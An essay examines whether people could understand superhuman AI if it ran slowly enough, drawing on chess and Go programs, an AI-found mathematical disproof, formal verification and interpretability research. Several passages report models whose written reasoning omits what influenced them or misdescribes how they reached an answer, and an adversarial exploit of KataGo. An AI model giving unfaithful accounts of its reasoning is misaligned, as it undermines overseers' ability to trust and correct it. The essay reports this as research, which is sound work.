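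On this reply, the important difference between people and dogs is the ability to read, choose and correct programs, which is not what computer scientists mean by universality. Their proof that a universal machine can compute anything that any Turing machine can does not show that no mind could be better than ours at seeing what a program is for.

People also differ in what they understand. Many adults never learn quantum physics, and it would be a strange coincidence if the threshold of universal understanding lay just below the people who do. Michael Vassar, another commenter on the 2008 post, asked whether Aaronson thought most people were like dogs in this respect because they didn't know certain mathematics. Aaronson answered only with a joke, but he could have said that someone who hasn't learned a subject may still be able to learn it. A person with several centuries, excellent teachers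 and nothing else to do might learn much that people now consider beyond them. Nobody can test this, and Aaronson's later conjecture leaves room for doubt by referring to a "reasonably intelligent" person. For most purposes, it would also be enough if some people could understand the machines and explain them to others.

### Carrying out steps without understanding them

The philosopher John Searle described the gap between following rules and understanding in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). He imagined a man in a room who knows no Chinese but has an elaborate rulebook for manipulating Chinese characters. People outside pass him questions written in Chinese. He follows the rules to produce excellent answers in Chinese, but understands neither the questions nor the answers.

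Searle wanted to show that running the right program isn't enough to make a computer understand anything. A common reply is that the man is only part of a system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. This may be a good defence of machine understanding, but it doesn't help Aaronson, because on this view the man himself still understands nothing. Similarly, someone who simulated a superhuman AI on paper might be part of a system that was having brilliant thoughts and still have no idea what those thoughts were about.

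Aaronson dismissed Searle's denial of machine understanding as a philosophical dead end. But someone who believes that machines understand things can still accept that a clerk who works through a machine's program by hand may not understand what the machine does.

A better answer is that Searle's man only obeys the rulebook, whereas someone with unlimited time could also investigate it. If you were given a list of several thousand operations on 0s and 1s, without being told that together they multiply two numbers, you could at first only carry them out. After a while you might notice that one group of operations always adds two digits and carries any overflow, and label that group "add". Later you might see that the list consists of repeated additions, each shifted one place to the left, which is long multiplication. You could then predict the result without going through the operations,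 and you would know why the method works.

A simulation is ideal for this kind of study because the investigator can see every part, repeat any computation exactly, and change one input to find out what else changes. Biologists studying a brain have nothing as good. The fourth premise is therefore much more plausible for an investigator than for a clerk.

It is still an assumption that useful descriptions like "add" exist for everything a superhuman mind does. People designed long multiplication so that other people could use it, but training produces an AI system's inner workings without requiring its parts to have simple jobs.

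### Thoughts too large for human memory

Even if simpler descriptions exist, they might be too large for a person to grasp. Psychologists estimate that people can hold only about four items in mind at once. Writing on paper lets us store more information, but it doesn't let us think about more of it at the same time. A machine might have a single thought with a thousand parts and see directly how they fit together.

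People deal with this limit by grouping things. Mathematicians name a complicated structure and treat it as a single object, and programmers do the same with pieces of code. Someone who could think about only four things at a time could combine four items into one, then four of the results into one, and so on. After ten levels, the object would have over a million parts (4¹⁰ is 1,048,576).

But this method works only if people can ignore most of what is inside one group while thinking about the others. That is roughly true of a well-designed program or a car. If each of a million parts affected each of the others in its own way, there would be about 500 billion pairs to consider, and any summary would leave out something important.

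Some results may have no explanation much shorter than the calculation that produced them, but this is compatible with Aaronson's conjecture. For example, a move in Go might be the best one only because of how billions of possible continuations turn out, with no pattern among them. The only explanation would then be that the calculation came out that way. A superhuman machine would have no deeper reason, so people would lack only the speed to do the calculation themselves.

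The more troubling case is an explanation that would be simple for a mind able to consider a thousand ideas at once, but that can't be broken into smaller pieces. A person could check every connection on paper and still never see why the whole had to be true. Mathematicians sometimes check every line of a very long proof and still feel that they don't know why the theorem holds.

Deutsch replies that people can add memory. Adding storage is easy, but increasing the number of ideas a person can consider at once would probably require altering the brain. A person altered in this way might well understand the machine, but that wouldn't prove Aaronson's conjecture that people could understand it as they are now.

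Nobody knows how common such indivisible explanations are. If they exist, people could follow the machine's reasoning one step at a time, so it would meet the definition of comprehensible in principle, but they would not understand it "perfectly well".

### Truths that might be closed to human minds

Some philosophers think the obstacle is the kind of concepts people can form, not memory or time. In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), Colin McGinn calls a mind "cognitively closed" to a property if its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to grasp that property. Monkeys, for example, cannot grasp the concept of an electron. McGinn argues that people are cognitively closed to whatever property of the brain explains consciousness. He thinks this property is natural and that another kind of mind might easily understand it.

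Noam Chomsky similarly distinguishes problems, which people may be able to solve, from mysteries, which are beyond them. He points out that a rat can't learn to run a maze that requires it to turn at every prime number. The particular structure of a rat's brain limits its abilities. Human brains have a particular structure too, so he thinks it would be surprising if people's abilities had no limits.

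Deutsch would reply that people differ from rats because they have language and mathematics. A rat can't represent the question of whether a number is prime. People can state problems they have no idea how to solve, and they can reason about things they can't picture, such as a space with ten dimensions. If someone can describe a concept in words or symbols, people at least have a way to begin studying it.

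Chomsky's answer is that physicists lowered their aims after Newton. Newton's theory of gravity had bodies acting on each other across empty space, which Newton himself found absurd. Physicists eventually stopped trying to make the world itself intelligible and settled for intelligible theories. If Chomsky is right, people can sometimes calculate with a concept and predict its consequences without grasping it in the way they would like.

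How much this matters depends on why we want to understand a machine. Someone deciding whether to trust its plan mainly needs to know what the machine is trying to do, what it is relying on and what would happen if it were wrong. An intelligible theory of the machine would be enough for that, even if some of its concepts never felt natural.

Explaining an AI's choices also differs from explaining consciousness, McGinn's example. Even a complete physical description of a brain doesn't seem to explain why there is any experience at all, whereas a complete record of an AI's computation contains all the causes of its choosing one design over another. Cognitive closure would threaten Aaronson's claim if the machine's reasons depended on a concept that people could not form. No one has produced an example of such a concept, though it's hard to see how anyone could. The arguments for closure show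 only that Deutsch may be wrong.

The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer, among others, has compared people to ants, which raises a slightly different worry. An ant crossing a motorway doesn't understand the motorway and has no idea that there is anything to understand. People may be in the same position, with their confidence that they could understand anything no better founded than an ant's would be.

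This is a good reason not to rely on the feeling that nothing is beyond us, but Aaronson's argument depends instead on results about computation, which ants can't discover and which hold for machines of any size. People studying an AI would also know that they had failed to understand something, because they could see the machine succeed at things they couldn't explain, and they would have a full record in which to look for the reason. The comparison with ants fits better for events in the wider world, where there would be no such record and people might not notice what a superhuman AI was causing.

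### How Aaronson's view has changed

In 2008, Aaronson wrote that if forced at gunpoint to guess, he would say that human-level AI was "a slog of many more centuries or millennia" away. He allowed that an unexpected discovery might bring it sooner. Yudkowsky objected in the comments that Aaronson was mistaking his ignorance of how to build AI for knowledge that it was far away. Aaronson replied that he thought of AI as a problem like cancer, with a million little keys that open doors to further doors, rather than a single key.

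This estimate affected what he thought people should do. Around 2013, he doubted that anyone could usefully work on making superhuman AI friendly to people, because so little was known about what it would be like. He also said that he would almost certainly see different tasks as most pressing if he thought there was a significant chance of AI within a few decades.

Aaronson began working part-time on AI safety at OpenAI in 2022, the year of his debate with Pinker. In a talk in early 2024, *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI*, he admitted that even in 2019 he had not expected anything like the language models of 2024. He also proposed that it was only a matter of years before AI matched or beat the best people at any contest with objective rules, provided that the contest wasn't designed specifically to tell people from machines and that AI could learn from enough examples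 of play.

One of several futures he described in the talk was that AI might surpass von Neumann and "become to us as we are to chimpanzees". He was discussing how such an AI might treat people, so this is compatible with his rejection of a similar comparison with animals in 2008. An AI could be as far above us in ability as we are above chimpanzees and still be comprehensible in extreme slow motion.

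Aaronson's September 2025 post, *The QMA Singularity*, describes his own research with Freek Witteveen. They were trying to prove a result about the limits of quantum computation, and needed to show that a certain quantity couldn't stay extremely close to 1 for long. Aaronson asked GPT-5, which after five minutes gave a confident answer that he could tell was wrong. He explained the mistake, and within half an hour of such exchanges it had suggested a function that solved the problem.

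Aaronson and Witteveen could easily check the AI's suggestion themselves. Aaronson later wrote that it "should have" been obvious to them, and a reader soon proposed a function that seemed even better. The AI found the idea sooner than they would have, but nobody needed extreme slow motion to understand it, as one would expect when working with roughly human-level AI.

By early 2026 Aaronson's timescale had changed completely. He asked himself whether the news of the previous few weeks would have looked to him, twenty years earlier, like the beginning of an AI singularity, and answered "yes, absolutely".

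In May 2026, after an OpenAI model had settled a mathematical question that had been open since 1946, Aaronson wrote in *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance* that the role of human mathematicians might shrink to, at most, deciding which questions interest them and understanding AI's answers. He didn't know whether to hope for this or dread it. He asked readers who doubted that AI would keep improving at mathematics what exactly they thought the ceiling would be, and why. In August, in *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*, he called 2026 "pretty clearly the last year" of research in mathematics and theoretical computer science in the familiar style. He thought AI would soon be better than him at most of what people expected of him, if it wasn't already.

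So Aaronson has clearly abandoned the timescale he gave in 2008. He does not withdraw the claim about comprehensibility in either of these posts, and the future he describes in May partly depends on it, because people can spend their time understanding AI's answers only if those answers are comprehensible to them.

His concern has nevertheless shifted from what is possible in principle to what people can manage in practice. In 2008, a reader asked how anyone could talk about greater-than-human intelligence without defining it. Aaronson suggested that one sign of it would be the ability to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem about prime numbers, in a second or less. The May 2026 post ends with an appeal to Chris Olah, who leads the team at Anthropic that studies what happens inside AI models. Aaronson writes that if he is soon to share the earth with entities that can prove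 the Riemann hypothesis after 30 seconds of thought, he hopes Olah will understand them "well enough to cause them to be nice". Olah's team would have to reach that understanding before such a machine did anything irreversible, so it would not be enough to know that people could understand it eventually.

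## What people have understood of machines that surpass them

Examples can show how well people have so far understood machines that outperform them, though they can't prove Aaronson's conjecture, which covers every AI that could exist. Chess and Go are the clearest cases, because a player who has understood a program's idea can demonstrate that understanding by finding good moves.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

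In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched inside AlphaZero for chess ideas that people did not have. They then tried to teach these ideas to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

AlphaZero combines a neural network, which judges positions, with a search through possible continuations. For each position, the network computes thousands of intermediate numbers. Schut and colleagues compared lines of play that AlphaZero had chosen with worse lines it had considered. They searched these numbers for simple patterns, which they called concepts, that distinguished the chosen line at every step, since such a pattern might correspond to the purpose of the moves.

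Many of these concepts were familiar or applied to only one position. To find the useful ones, the researchers trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated a concept, then tested whether it chose better moves in new positions of the same kind. This test eliminated 97.6 percent of the concepts. The researchers then removed 27.1 percent of those left because AlphaZero's games did not account for them consistently better than grandmasters' games did.

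The grandmasters first tried puzzles based on the surviving concepts. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. They found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles before studying and in 24 of 51 afterwards. All four improved, one from 0 to 5 out of 12. Results improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2.

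Schut and colleagues call their study only a proof of concept. It had four participants and no comparison group that practised on other difficult puzzles. The grandmasters may simply have learned to look for stranger moves, although players at their level already do that.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster wanted to put a bishop on a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, let a pawn attack it, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. This looks like a wasted move, but the pawn's advance weakens the defence of Black's king. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for two lesser pieces and still have the better position. If the pawn had not advanced, the sacrifice would lose.

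Once someone points this out, an ordinary club player can follow it. The general concept is harder to state. Schut and colleagues describe it as using an opponent's weaknesses for long-term and preventive purposes, but they say it isn't clear exactly what their examples have in common. The grandmaster who studied this concept scored 0 out of 4 beforehand and 2 out of 4 afterward. People can apparently learn to use an idea that nobody can define, and they learn much of chess the same way.

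*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), a preprint of the study, went further and described AlphaZero's knowledge as "ultimately not beyond human grasp". The abstract of the published version does not repeat this claim. The experiment could hardly have shown that the claim was true, because the researchers kept only concepts that a weaker network could learn from a few examples. They would probably have filtered out an idea beyond human grasp before any grandmaster saw it.

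### What Go players learned

In 2016, AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol surprised Lee and the commentators. AlphaGo had calculated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a person would play it, according to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*. After losing to a later version in 2017, the world's top player, Ke Jie, said that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go". *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* quotes the remark and adds that within months another version had beaten Ke's opponent by 89 games to 11.

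In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves from professional Go games played between 1950 and 2021. They used KataGo, a superhuman program, to compare the player's chance of winning after each move with the chance after the move KataGo preferred. The quality of the players' decisions had changed little in 66 years, but it rose substantially after 2016 and 2017, when AlphaGo beat Lee and other superhuman programs appeared.

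Players also began to depart from known sequences earlier in the game. Before the programs appeared, the move that made a game different from all earlier ones was on average 0.61 points worse than other moves on the researchers' quality index. Afterwards it was about 0.09 points worse, even though the other moves had improved too.

Players might have achieved this by memorising the programs' moves. Shin and colleagues tested that explanation in several ways:

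- They looked only at the 60 percent of moves that differed from the program's choice. These had improved as well.
- They looked at moves 21 to 50. By move 21, 99 percent of games had departed from every earlier game, so players could not have memorised the right reply, but their decisions had still improved.
- They looked at moves made just after an opponent had departed from the program's preferred line. Players handled these situations better too.

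The timing alone doesn't prove that the programs caused the improvement. *Computers and chess masters* describes a natural experiment that gives better evidence. Go players in the Korean army, who had no access to such a program, did not improve significantly, while players with access did.

So professionals learned something general enough to use in positions they had never seen, but they did not come close to catching up with the machines. *Computers and chess masters* cites a study by Choi and colleagues in which their improvement levelled off in less than two years, at about two percentage points. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* reports that no human player has reached a rating above 3,900, while AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. By the usual formula, a person rated 3,900 would win about one game in 1,600 against AlphaGo Zero.

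Some of this gap comes from calculation. When DeepMind switched off AlphaGo Zero's search and let the network choose moves by judgement alone, its rating fell to 3,055, below those of the best human players. Professionals may therefore have learned much of what they could from the program's judgement and still lose because they can't examine as many continuations. These studies can't rule out that some of the remaining gap comes from ideas people can't learn.

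### Chess endings that nobody can explain

People have understood much less of endgame databases, which contain perfect play for every chess position with only a few pieces left. Programmers build them backwards by listing all the positions, marking those that are already checkmate, and then marking the positions from which a player can force one of these. Repeating this last step eventually identifies every win, draw and loss. The largest complete databases cover positions with up to seven pieces, counting the kings, and some of the wins take more than 500 moves.

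In 1991, the computer scientist Lewis Stiller found a position in which a king, rook and knight need 243 moves to force a decisive gain against a king and two knights. The chess writer Tim Krabbé called the moves incomprehensible and thought a grandmaster would be no better at such endings than someone who had learned chess the day before.

People have learned from smaller databases. In the late 1970s, Ken Thompson, a pioneer of computer chess, challenged the American champion Walter Browne to beat a database with a queen against its rook. Players considered this ending fairly easy, but the database defended in ways that broke the usual principles, and Browne failed to win within the 50 moves the rules allowed. He studied the ending for a few weeks, tried again, and captured the rook on the 50th move. The grandmaster John Nunn later wrote several books of practical advice based on databases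 with up to five pieces.

Nobody has managed this for the longest wins. Perhaps nobody has yet found the concepts that would make sense of them. Or the moves, like the hypothetical Go move discussed earlier, may have no explanation beyond the calculation itself.

Chess endgame databases are a poor guide to what superhuman AI would be like in most fields. They work only because someone can list every position in the endgames they cover, which is impossible for the whole of chess, let alone chemistry or economics. AlphaZero's network can't store an answer for every position, so it has to rely on regularities that hold across many positions. People have some chance of learning these regularities, though they might find them too complicated.

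### The unit distance problem

Mathematics is a harder test than games because people must understand a new result without clear rules for what counts as a good move. In 1946, the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A row of points spaced one unit apart gives n − 1 pairs, and a large square grid with the same spacing gives nearly 2n.

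Erdős did better by rescaling the grid so that a different distance became the unit. In a grid with whole-number coordinates, each point away from the edges has four neighbours at distance 1 but 16 at distance √65, because 65 equals both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7². If √65 becomes the unit, a very large grid has nearly 8n unit-distance pairs. By choosing better distances as the grid grew, Erdős obtained about n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs, where c is a constant. The exponent falls towards 1 as n increases. He conjectured that no arrangement could keep it above 1 by a fixed amount.

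On 20 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved the unit distance conjecture. Lijie Chen, an OpenAI researcher, had given the problem to an unreleased model, which produced a proof in one attempt. People then used another OpenAI tool to improve the presentation. Chen's colleagues Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney checked the proof and asked outside experts to do the same. Daniel Litt, a mathematician who knew the relevant number theory, soon became convinced it was correct. He and eight others then wrote *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), which gives a shorter version of the proof and their comments on it.

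Erdős's grid corresponds to the numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. He kept this number system and used more and more prime numbers. The model instead kept the prime numbers fixed and used a sequence of richer number systems. You can picture each system as a regular lattice of points in a space with many dimensions, and the number of dimensions grows along the sequence. Flattening a suitable piece of such a lattice onto a plane leaves a very large number of pairs of points at distance 1.

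Will Sawin, one of the nine, explains why people would have had trouble finding this. The natural way to generalise Erdős's grid is to use a different number system and keep it fixed while the set of points grows. This gives Erdős's result again whichever system you choose, so people had no obvious reason to try a whole sequence of them. Jacob Tsimerman, another of the nine, had briefly looked for a counterexample and thought of letting the number of dimensions grow, but found it "a very scary dynamic". Most people who worked on the problem were probably trying to prove Erdős right.

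The experts confirmed that the proof was correct and also simplified it. The model had controlled the behaviour of many prime numbers at once, and Sawin saw that controlling one was enough. Victor Wang suggested a simpler sequence of number systems. Alon and colleagues call the original argument "unnecessarily subtle", and their complete version is a few pages that a reader who has taken a graduate course in number theory can follow.

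The simplified proof gave an exponent of about 1 + 6 × 10⁻³⁸. *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (Sawin, 2026) raised it to 1.014. With the earlier exponent, the bound would not reach twice n, the number of points, until n had more than 10³⁶ digits. With Sawin's exponent, it does so at about 2 × 10²¹ points, if we ignore a constant. Sawin sharpened every step. For example, the earlier proofs needed certain primes to split into as many factors as possible in the new number systems, but he let them split less completely, which is much easier to arrange.

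He also worked out why the same approach runs into serious obstacles with two related problems, including the three-dimensional version. Someone who had only been told that the proof was valid could not have simplified it, strengthened it or explained where it stops working. By any ordinary standard, these mathematicians understood the proof within weeks.

### Whether the experts gained insight

People can understand a proof without learning much from it. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website about Erdős's problems, asked whether mathematicians now understand discrete geometry better, and answered "a moderated yes". The proof showed that number theory has much more to contribute to such questions than they had suspected. But it contained no powerful new geometric tools, which he thinks proving the conjecture would probably have required.

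Timothy Gowers suggests measuring how hard a proof is by the shortest list of hints from which an expert could reconstruct it. His hints for the unit distance problem begin with looking for a counterexample and end with trying a sequence of number systems with more and more dimensions. He guesses that the list would be fairly short, and shorter than the one for the best human work on a closely related problem. Melanie Matchett Wood believes that the experts who studied the AI's counterexample would have found one themselves if they had spent the same amount of time looking.

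If they are right, the model knew more and was more patient than people, but its thoughts were of a kind that people could have had. The case is therefore good evidence that people can understand what current AI discovers, but weak evidence about AI whose thinking is of much higher quality than theirs. Gowers's measure could help identify such an AI, because its proofs would need lists of hints too long for any expert to guess. He expects AI to solve many problems that people will find hard to dismiss as easier than they had thought.

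Mathematicians have sometimes learned more from an AI's answer than they had asked for. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* describes a group that used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that writes and improves programs, to study the ways of shuffling a deck of cards. AlphaEvolve produced a program of about 50 lines. Jordan Ellenberg, a member of the group, noticed that the program shrank to about five lines when the number of cards was a power of two. The group analysed the short version and discovered that the arrangements formed cubes in many dimensions, a structure that mathematicians had overlooked for 50 years.

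In another case, Ravi Vakil and his colleagues could follow an AI's proof line by line, and they learned from it how to prove something more general. Akshay Venkatesh, also quoted in the article, worries that mathematicians who rely on AI will lose the direct experience of understanding mathematics. This could happen even if every proof were comprehensible, because people might stop working through them.

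### Ten more results

On 1 August 2026, OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a set of results from an internal version of its Astra model. The company said that nobody had made progress on the main result of any of these problems for at least ten years. The problems come from fields as different as group theory, high-dimensional geometry and lattice-based cryptography, according to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026).

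OpenAI released a 249-page manuscript and proofs that a computer can check along with the announcement (Quartz, 2026). Scientific American reports that experts grew frustrated reading the manuscript, and judges the model's academic rigour to be far behind people's.

A dispute about one of the results shows what the frustration could involve. The permanent is a number calculated from a square table of numbers. It resembles the better-known determinant but seems much harder to compute. The model proved that computing the permanent of a table with n rows and n columns takes a number of additions and multiplications that grows at least as fast as n² log log n. The previous bound was n², the number of entries in the table. Aaronson wrote that this result excited him most.

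Two readers of Aaronson's blog disagreed. One wrote that methods from the 1980s already gave stronger bounds for other formulas, and that "we didn't learn any new ideas" for proving such bounds. The other complained that the manuscript presented known techniques without proper credit, but accepted that applying them to the permanent took real work. Aaronson asked why the old bound had lasted for decades if it was so easy to improve.

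Both critics understood the proof well enough to say which parts were new. They were disappointed that it contained too little to learn, which is almost the opposite of finding a machine incomprehensible.

The ten results are not a random sample of what the model can produce. Willison (2026) points out that OpenAI did not say how many other problems the model failed to solve. He reports that each problem cost less than $2,000, while Scientific American gives $2,000 as the total. Epoch AI prefers controlled tests, in which the organisers choose the problems in advance and report every result. Selection can also affect how comprehensible the model's proofs seem, because a company has more reason to announce proofs that experts can appreciate than ones that baffle them.

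OpenAI also published an account of how the model found the proofs. According to Willison, a language model wrote this account from reasoning records that the company has not released. Outsiders can check the proofs but not whether the account is accurate.

### Checking without understanding

Melanie Matchett Wood warns that it will often be easier for AI to convince people that it has a proof than to find a correct one. Formal proof is a defence against this. In a language such as Lean, authors write each step precisely enough for a small program to check it against fixed rules of logic. They can leave a gap by writing "sorry", but Quartz reports that the formal proofs of OpenAI's ten results never use it.

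*Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a 14,831-line formal version of the unit distance proof. An independent version is about 33,000 lines long. Both assume two older theorems without proving them, and the researchers behind the shorter version compared these assumptions with the original publications by hand.

People must also check that the formal statement means what they think it means. If a definition is wrong, the program may correctly verify a theorem about something else. But people need to understand only the statement and its definitions, which may take up a page, and the program can check the remaining thousands of lines.

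A valid proof may offer no insight. In 2016, Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a computer to investigate whether one can colour whole numbers red or blue so that no three numbers satisfying a² + b² = c² all have the same colour. They found that this is possible for the numbers up to 7,824, but not for those up to 7,825. Their proof took up 200 terabytes. Other programs can verify it, but it doesn't explain why the limit is where it is.

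Some answers are easy to check even without a formal proof. According to Epoch AI, the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in July 2026 and said that he had found it using Claude Fable 5. The conjecture is about rules that use polynomials to move the points of a space. If a certain quantity calculated from such a rule is the same nonzero number everywhere, then another polynomial rule is supposed to reverse it. To check a counterexample, you calculate that quantity and find two points that the rule moves to the same place. A good student can do this without knowing where the rule came from.

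In an interactive proof, someone questions a more powerful machine and becomes convinced by its answers. Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson devised a famous example in the 1980s. Suppose you have two networks, each with a thousand numbered points and lines between some of them. The networks are the same if you can turn one into the other by renumbering its points. A machine could easily prove they were the same by giving you the right numbering. But if it claims they are different, you can't check by trying all the numberings yourself.

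You can test the claim as follows:

1. Toss a coin where the machine can't see it, and use the result to choose one of the two networks.
2. Renumber the points of that network at random, and show the machine the result.
3. Ask which of the original networks you started from.

If the networks really are different, a sufficiently powerful machine can always answer correctly. If they are the same, the renumbered network contains no information about which one you chose, so the machine can only guess, with a 1 in 2 chance of being right. The chance of guessing correctly in all 20 rounds is 1 in 1,048,576. After 20 correct answers, you have excellent evidence that the networks are different, but you may still have no idea how they differ.

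Adi Shamir proved in 1990 that interactive proofs exist for a very large class of problems, including which player would win with perfect play in many board games with a limited number of moves. In principle, a powerful enough machine could convince you that White wins from some position without explaining a single move, in an exchange far shorter than a list of all the possible games.

These methods let people rely on some results from a machine whose reasoning they can't follow. But they work only for questions with a precise mathematical form. A check also covers only what someone thought to check, so a proof that a program calculates the right answer would not show that the program does nothing else.

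### Human-level minds and their own brains

People have done much worse at understanding inner workings than at understanding results. Every person is a human-level system, for example, but nobody can explain in detail how a human brain recognises a face or produces a sentence. The brain has about 86 billion nerve cells, and biologists still can't reliably use the wiring diagram of a small roundworm's 302 nerve cells, published in 1986, to predict what the worm will do.

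People have little access to how their own minds work. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. They said they had chosen based on quality, and when the researchers asked whether the position might have influenced them, almost everyone denied it.

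How easily people can understand a system depends on whether anyone designed its parts to have separate jobs, not on how its abilities compare with ours. Engineers understand pocket calculators completely, even though calculators outperform people at arithmetic. Nobody designed the parts of brains or trained networks that way, so a trained network would not become easy to understand just by thinking about as well as a person.

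Even complete access to a system's parts is not enough to understand it. In 2017, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard methods of neuroscience to a simple microprocessor running old video games. They disabled its transistors one at a time and found some that seemed necessary only for Donkey Kong. But each transistor performs an elementary operation that isn't specific to any game, so it would be wrong to call these the Donkey Kong transistors. The methods found many patterns but did not reveal how the chip worked.

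People who don't know how a machine works inside can miss serious weaknesses in it. In 2023, the amateur Go player Kellin Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, the program that Shin and colleagues had used to judge professionals. He used a strategy that researchers had discovered by training another program to look for flaws. The strategy was to slowly surround a group of KataGo's stones that formed a loop, a danger that an ordinary human player would notice. People had studied KataGo's excellent moves for years without discovering this weakness.

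### Tracing what language models do

The experts who studied the unit distance proof could read some of the model's written reasoning. Arul Shankar noticed that the model had spent most of its effort looking for a counterexample, and had tried many ideas quickly before working methodically on the right one. Reading the reasoning was useful, but written reasoning can leave out what determines an answer. Gowers suggested that much more thinking might have gone on behind each written step.

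In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested whether AI models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers by slipping hints into questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25 percent of the time, and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 did so 39 percent of the time.

Researchers have to study the numbers inside a model to find out what it is doing without relying on what it writes. In March 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku produces some of its answers. The individual units of such a network usually have no clear meaning, so the researchers trained a substitute for parts of the network, whose units were more numerous and easier to interpret. One unit might respond to mentions of Texas and another to words with a particular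 rhyme. The researchers could then draw a diagram of which units influenced which others, and test it by changing the original model's internal numbers.

When researchers asked a language model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, units for Texas became active and led to the answer "Austin". When the researchers replaced the activity for Texas with activity for California, the model answered "Sacramento". In another test, the model wrote a rhyming couplet. It selected a possible rhyme before it began the second line, then wrote the line to end with that word.

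The model added 36 and 59 by two routes at once. One route estimated the sum, while the other computed its last digit, 5. When asked how it had done this, the model described the school method of adding the last digits and carrying the one. Like Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers, it gave a plausible explanation that did not match what had happened.

These are real discoveries about processes nobody designed, and they support the idea that investigators can find simpler descriptions of what happens inside a trained system. But the method gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. When they ran the substitute model on its own, its most likely next word matched the original model's in about half of cases. Even the successful diagrams covered only a small part of what the model was doing.

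Later in 2025, Wes Gurnee and colleagues, also at Anthropic, explained one small ability in much more detail. When text has lines of a fixed width, Claude 3.5 Haiku can predict where the next line break will come. It represents the number of characters in the current line so far as a position along a curve in a space with several dimensions, and represents the line width in a similar way. It compares the two by rotating one curve relative to the other. The task is simple enough that typewriters did much the same with a bell, but the researchers needed considerable mathematical work to find out how the model did it.

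Claude 3.5 Haiku was a small model even in 2025, and it was not superhuman across most intellectual work. Anthropic estimated that a person needed a few hours to understand one of its diagrams, even for a prompt of only a few dozen words.

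## What following a faster mind would cost

A reader who spends three hours on a diagram of something a model did in one second has taken about 10,000 times as long as the model. That ratio is a useful value to try for k, the slowdown factor in Aaronson's conjecture that people could understand any AI if it ran slowly enough. At that value, a person would need 10,000 hours to follow one hour of machine thought, which is about 417 days without sleep or five years of full-time work. At Aaronson's own figure of 10²⁰, following a single second would take three trillion years.

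### The largest k that fits into a career

If a machine thinks for T hours and a person has H hours to follow it all, then k, the number of hours the person needs for each hour of machine thought, can be at most H/T. Someone who works 2,000 hours a year for 40 years has 80,000 hours. At a k of 80,000, that person could follow one hour of machine thought in a whole career, and much less with a shorter deadline.

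| Working time available | Largest k for one hour of thought | Largest k for one second of thought |
|---|---|---|
| A day | 8 | 28,800 |
| A week | 40 | 144,000 |
| A year | 2,000 | 7.2 million |
| A working life | 80,000 | 288 million |

An AI can satisfy the conjecture and still be far beyond anything in this table.

If a human-level AI thought 40 times faster than people and explained itself well, k might be about 40, and a person could follow an hour of its work in a 40-hour week. A machine that never stops runs for about 8,770 hours a year, so even at a k of 1, keeping up with it would take more than four full-time readers, and keeping up with a million copies would take more than four million.

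People seldom need to follow everything, though. Much of the thinking about a hard problem goes into attempts that fail, and a reader can skip those.

### Sharing the reading

Several people can also divide the work. Suppose some reasoning takes 10,000 hours to follow and splits neatly into parts. A hundred people could each read a hundredth of it in 100 hours. For anyone to understand the whole, a coordinator must then read a summary from each of them, which takes another 100 hours if each summary takes an hour. The process would take 200 hours, or five weeks of full-time work instead of five years.

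With one coordinator, adding readers beyond a certain number makes the work take longer. A thousand people could finish their parts in 10 hours, but the coordinator would then have 1,000 hours of summaries to read. In general, if the whole takes R hours to read and each summary takes c hours, n readers and a coordinator need R/n + nc hours. This is smallest when n is √(R/c), which is 100 in this example.

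Layers of coordinators do better. A thousand people read for 10 hours each, a hundred others read ten of their summaries each, ten more read ten summaries of those each, and one person reads the last ten. That takes 1,111 people and 40 hours, ignoring the time spent writing summaries. An organisation could therefore cope with a k in the tens of thousands for something important enough, but not with 10²⁰. At that ratio, if all eight billion people on earth read full time for 40 years and divided the work perfectly, they would get through about a fortieth of a second of the faster mind's thinking.

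This calculation assumes that the reasoning can be divided cleanly among readers and that summaries lose nothing important. In practice, the person at the top would know the conclusions and only a few of the reasons. Checking is easier to divide than understanding. One reader can confirm that step 500 follows from step 499 without knowing whether step 499 is true, and if every step passes, the whole argument does too. But two readers may interpret the same term differently without either noticing.

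Even a group of experts may be unable to check a proof. The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* describes Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, which combined hundreds of pages of argument with extensive computer calculations. After years of work, the journal's referees could not certify the proof as a whole, so Hales looked for a way to have a computer check it.

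### Why fast thinking does not mean equally fast results

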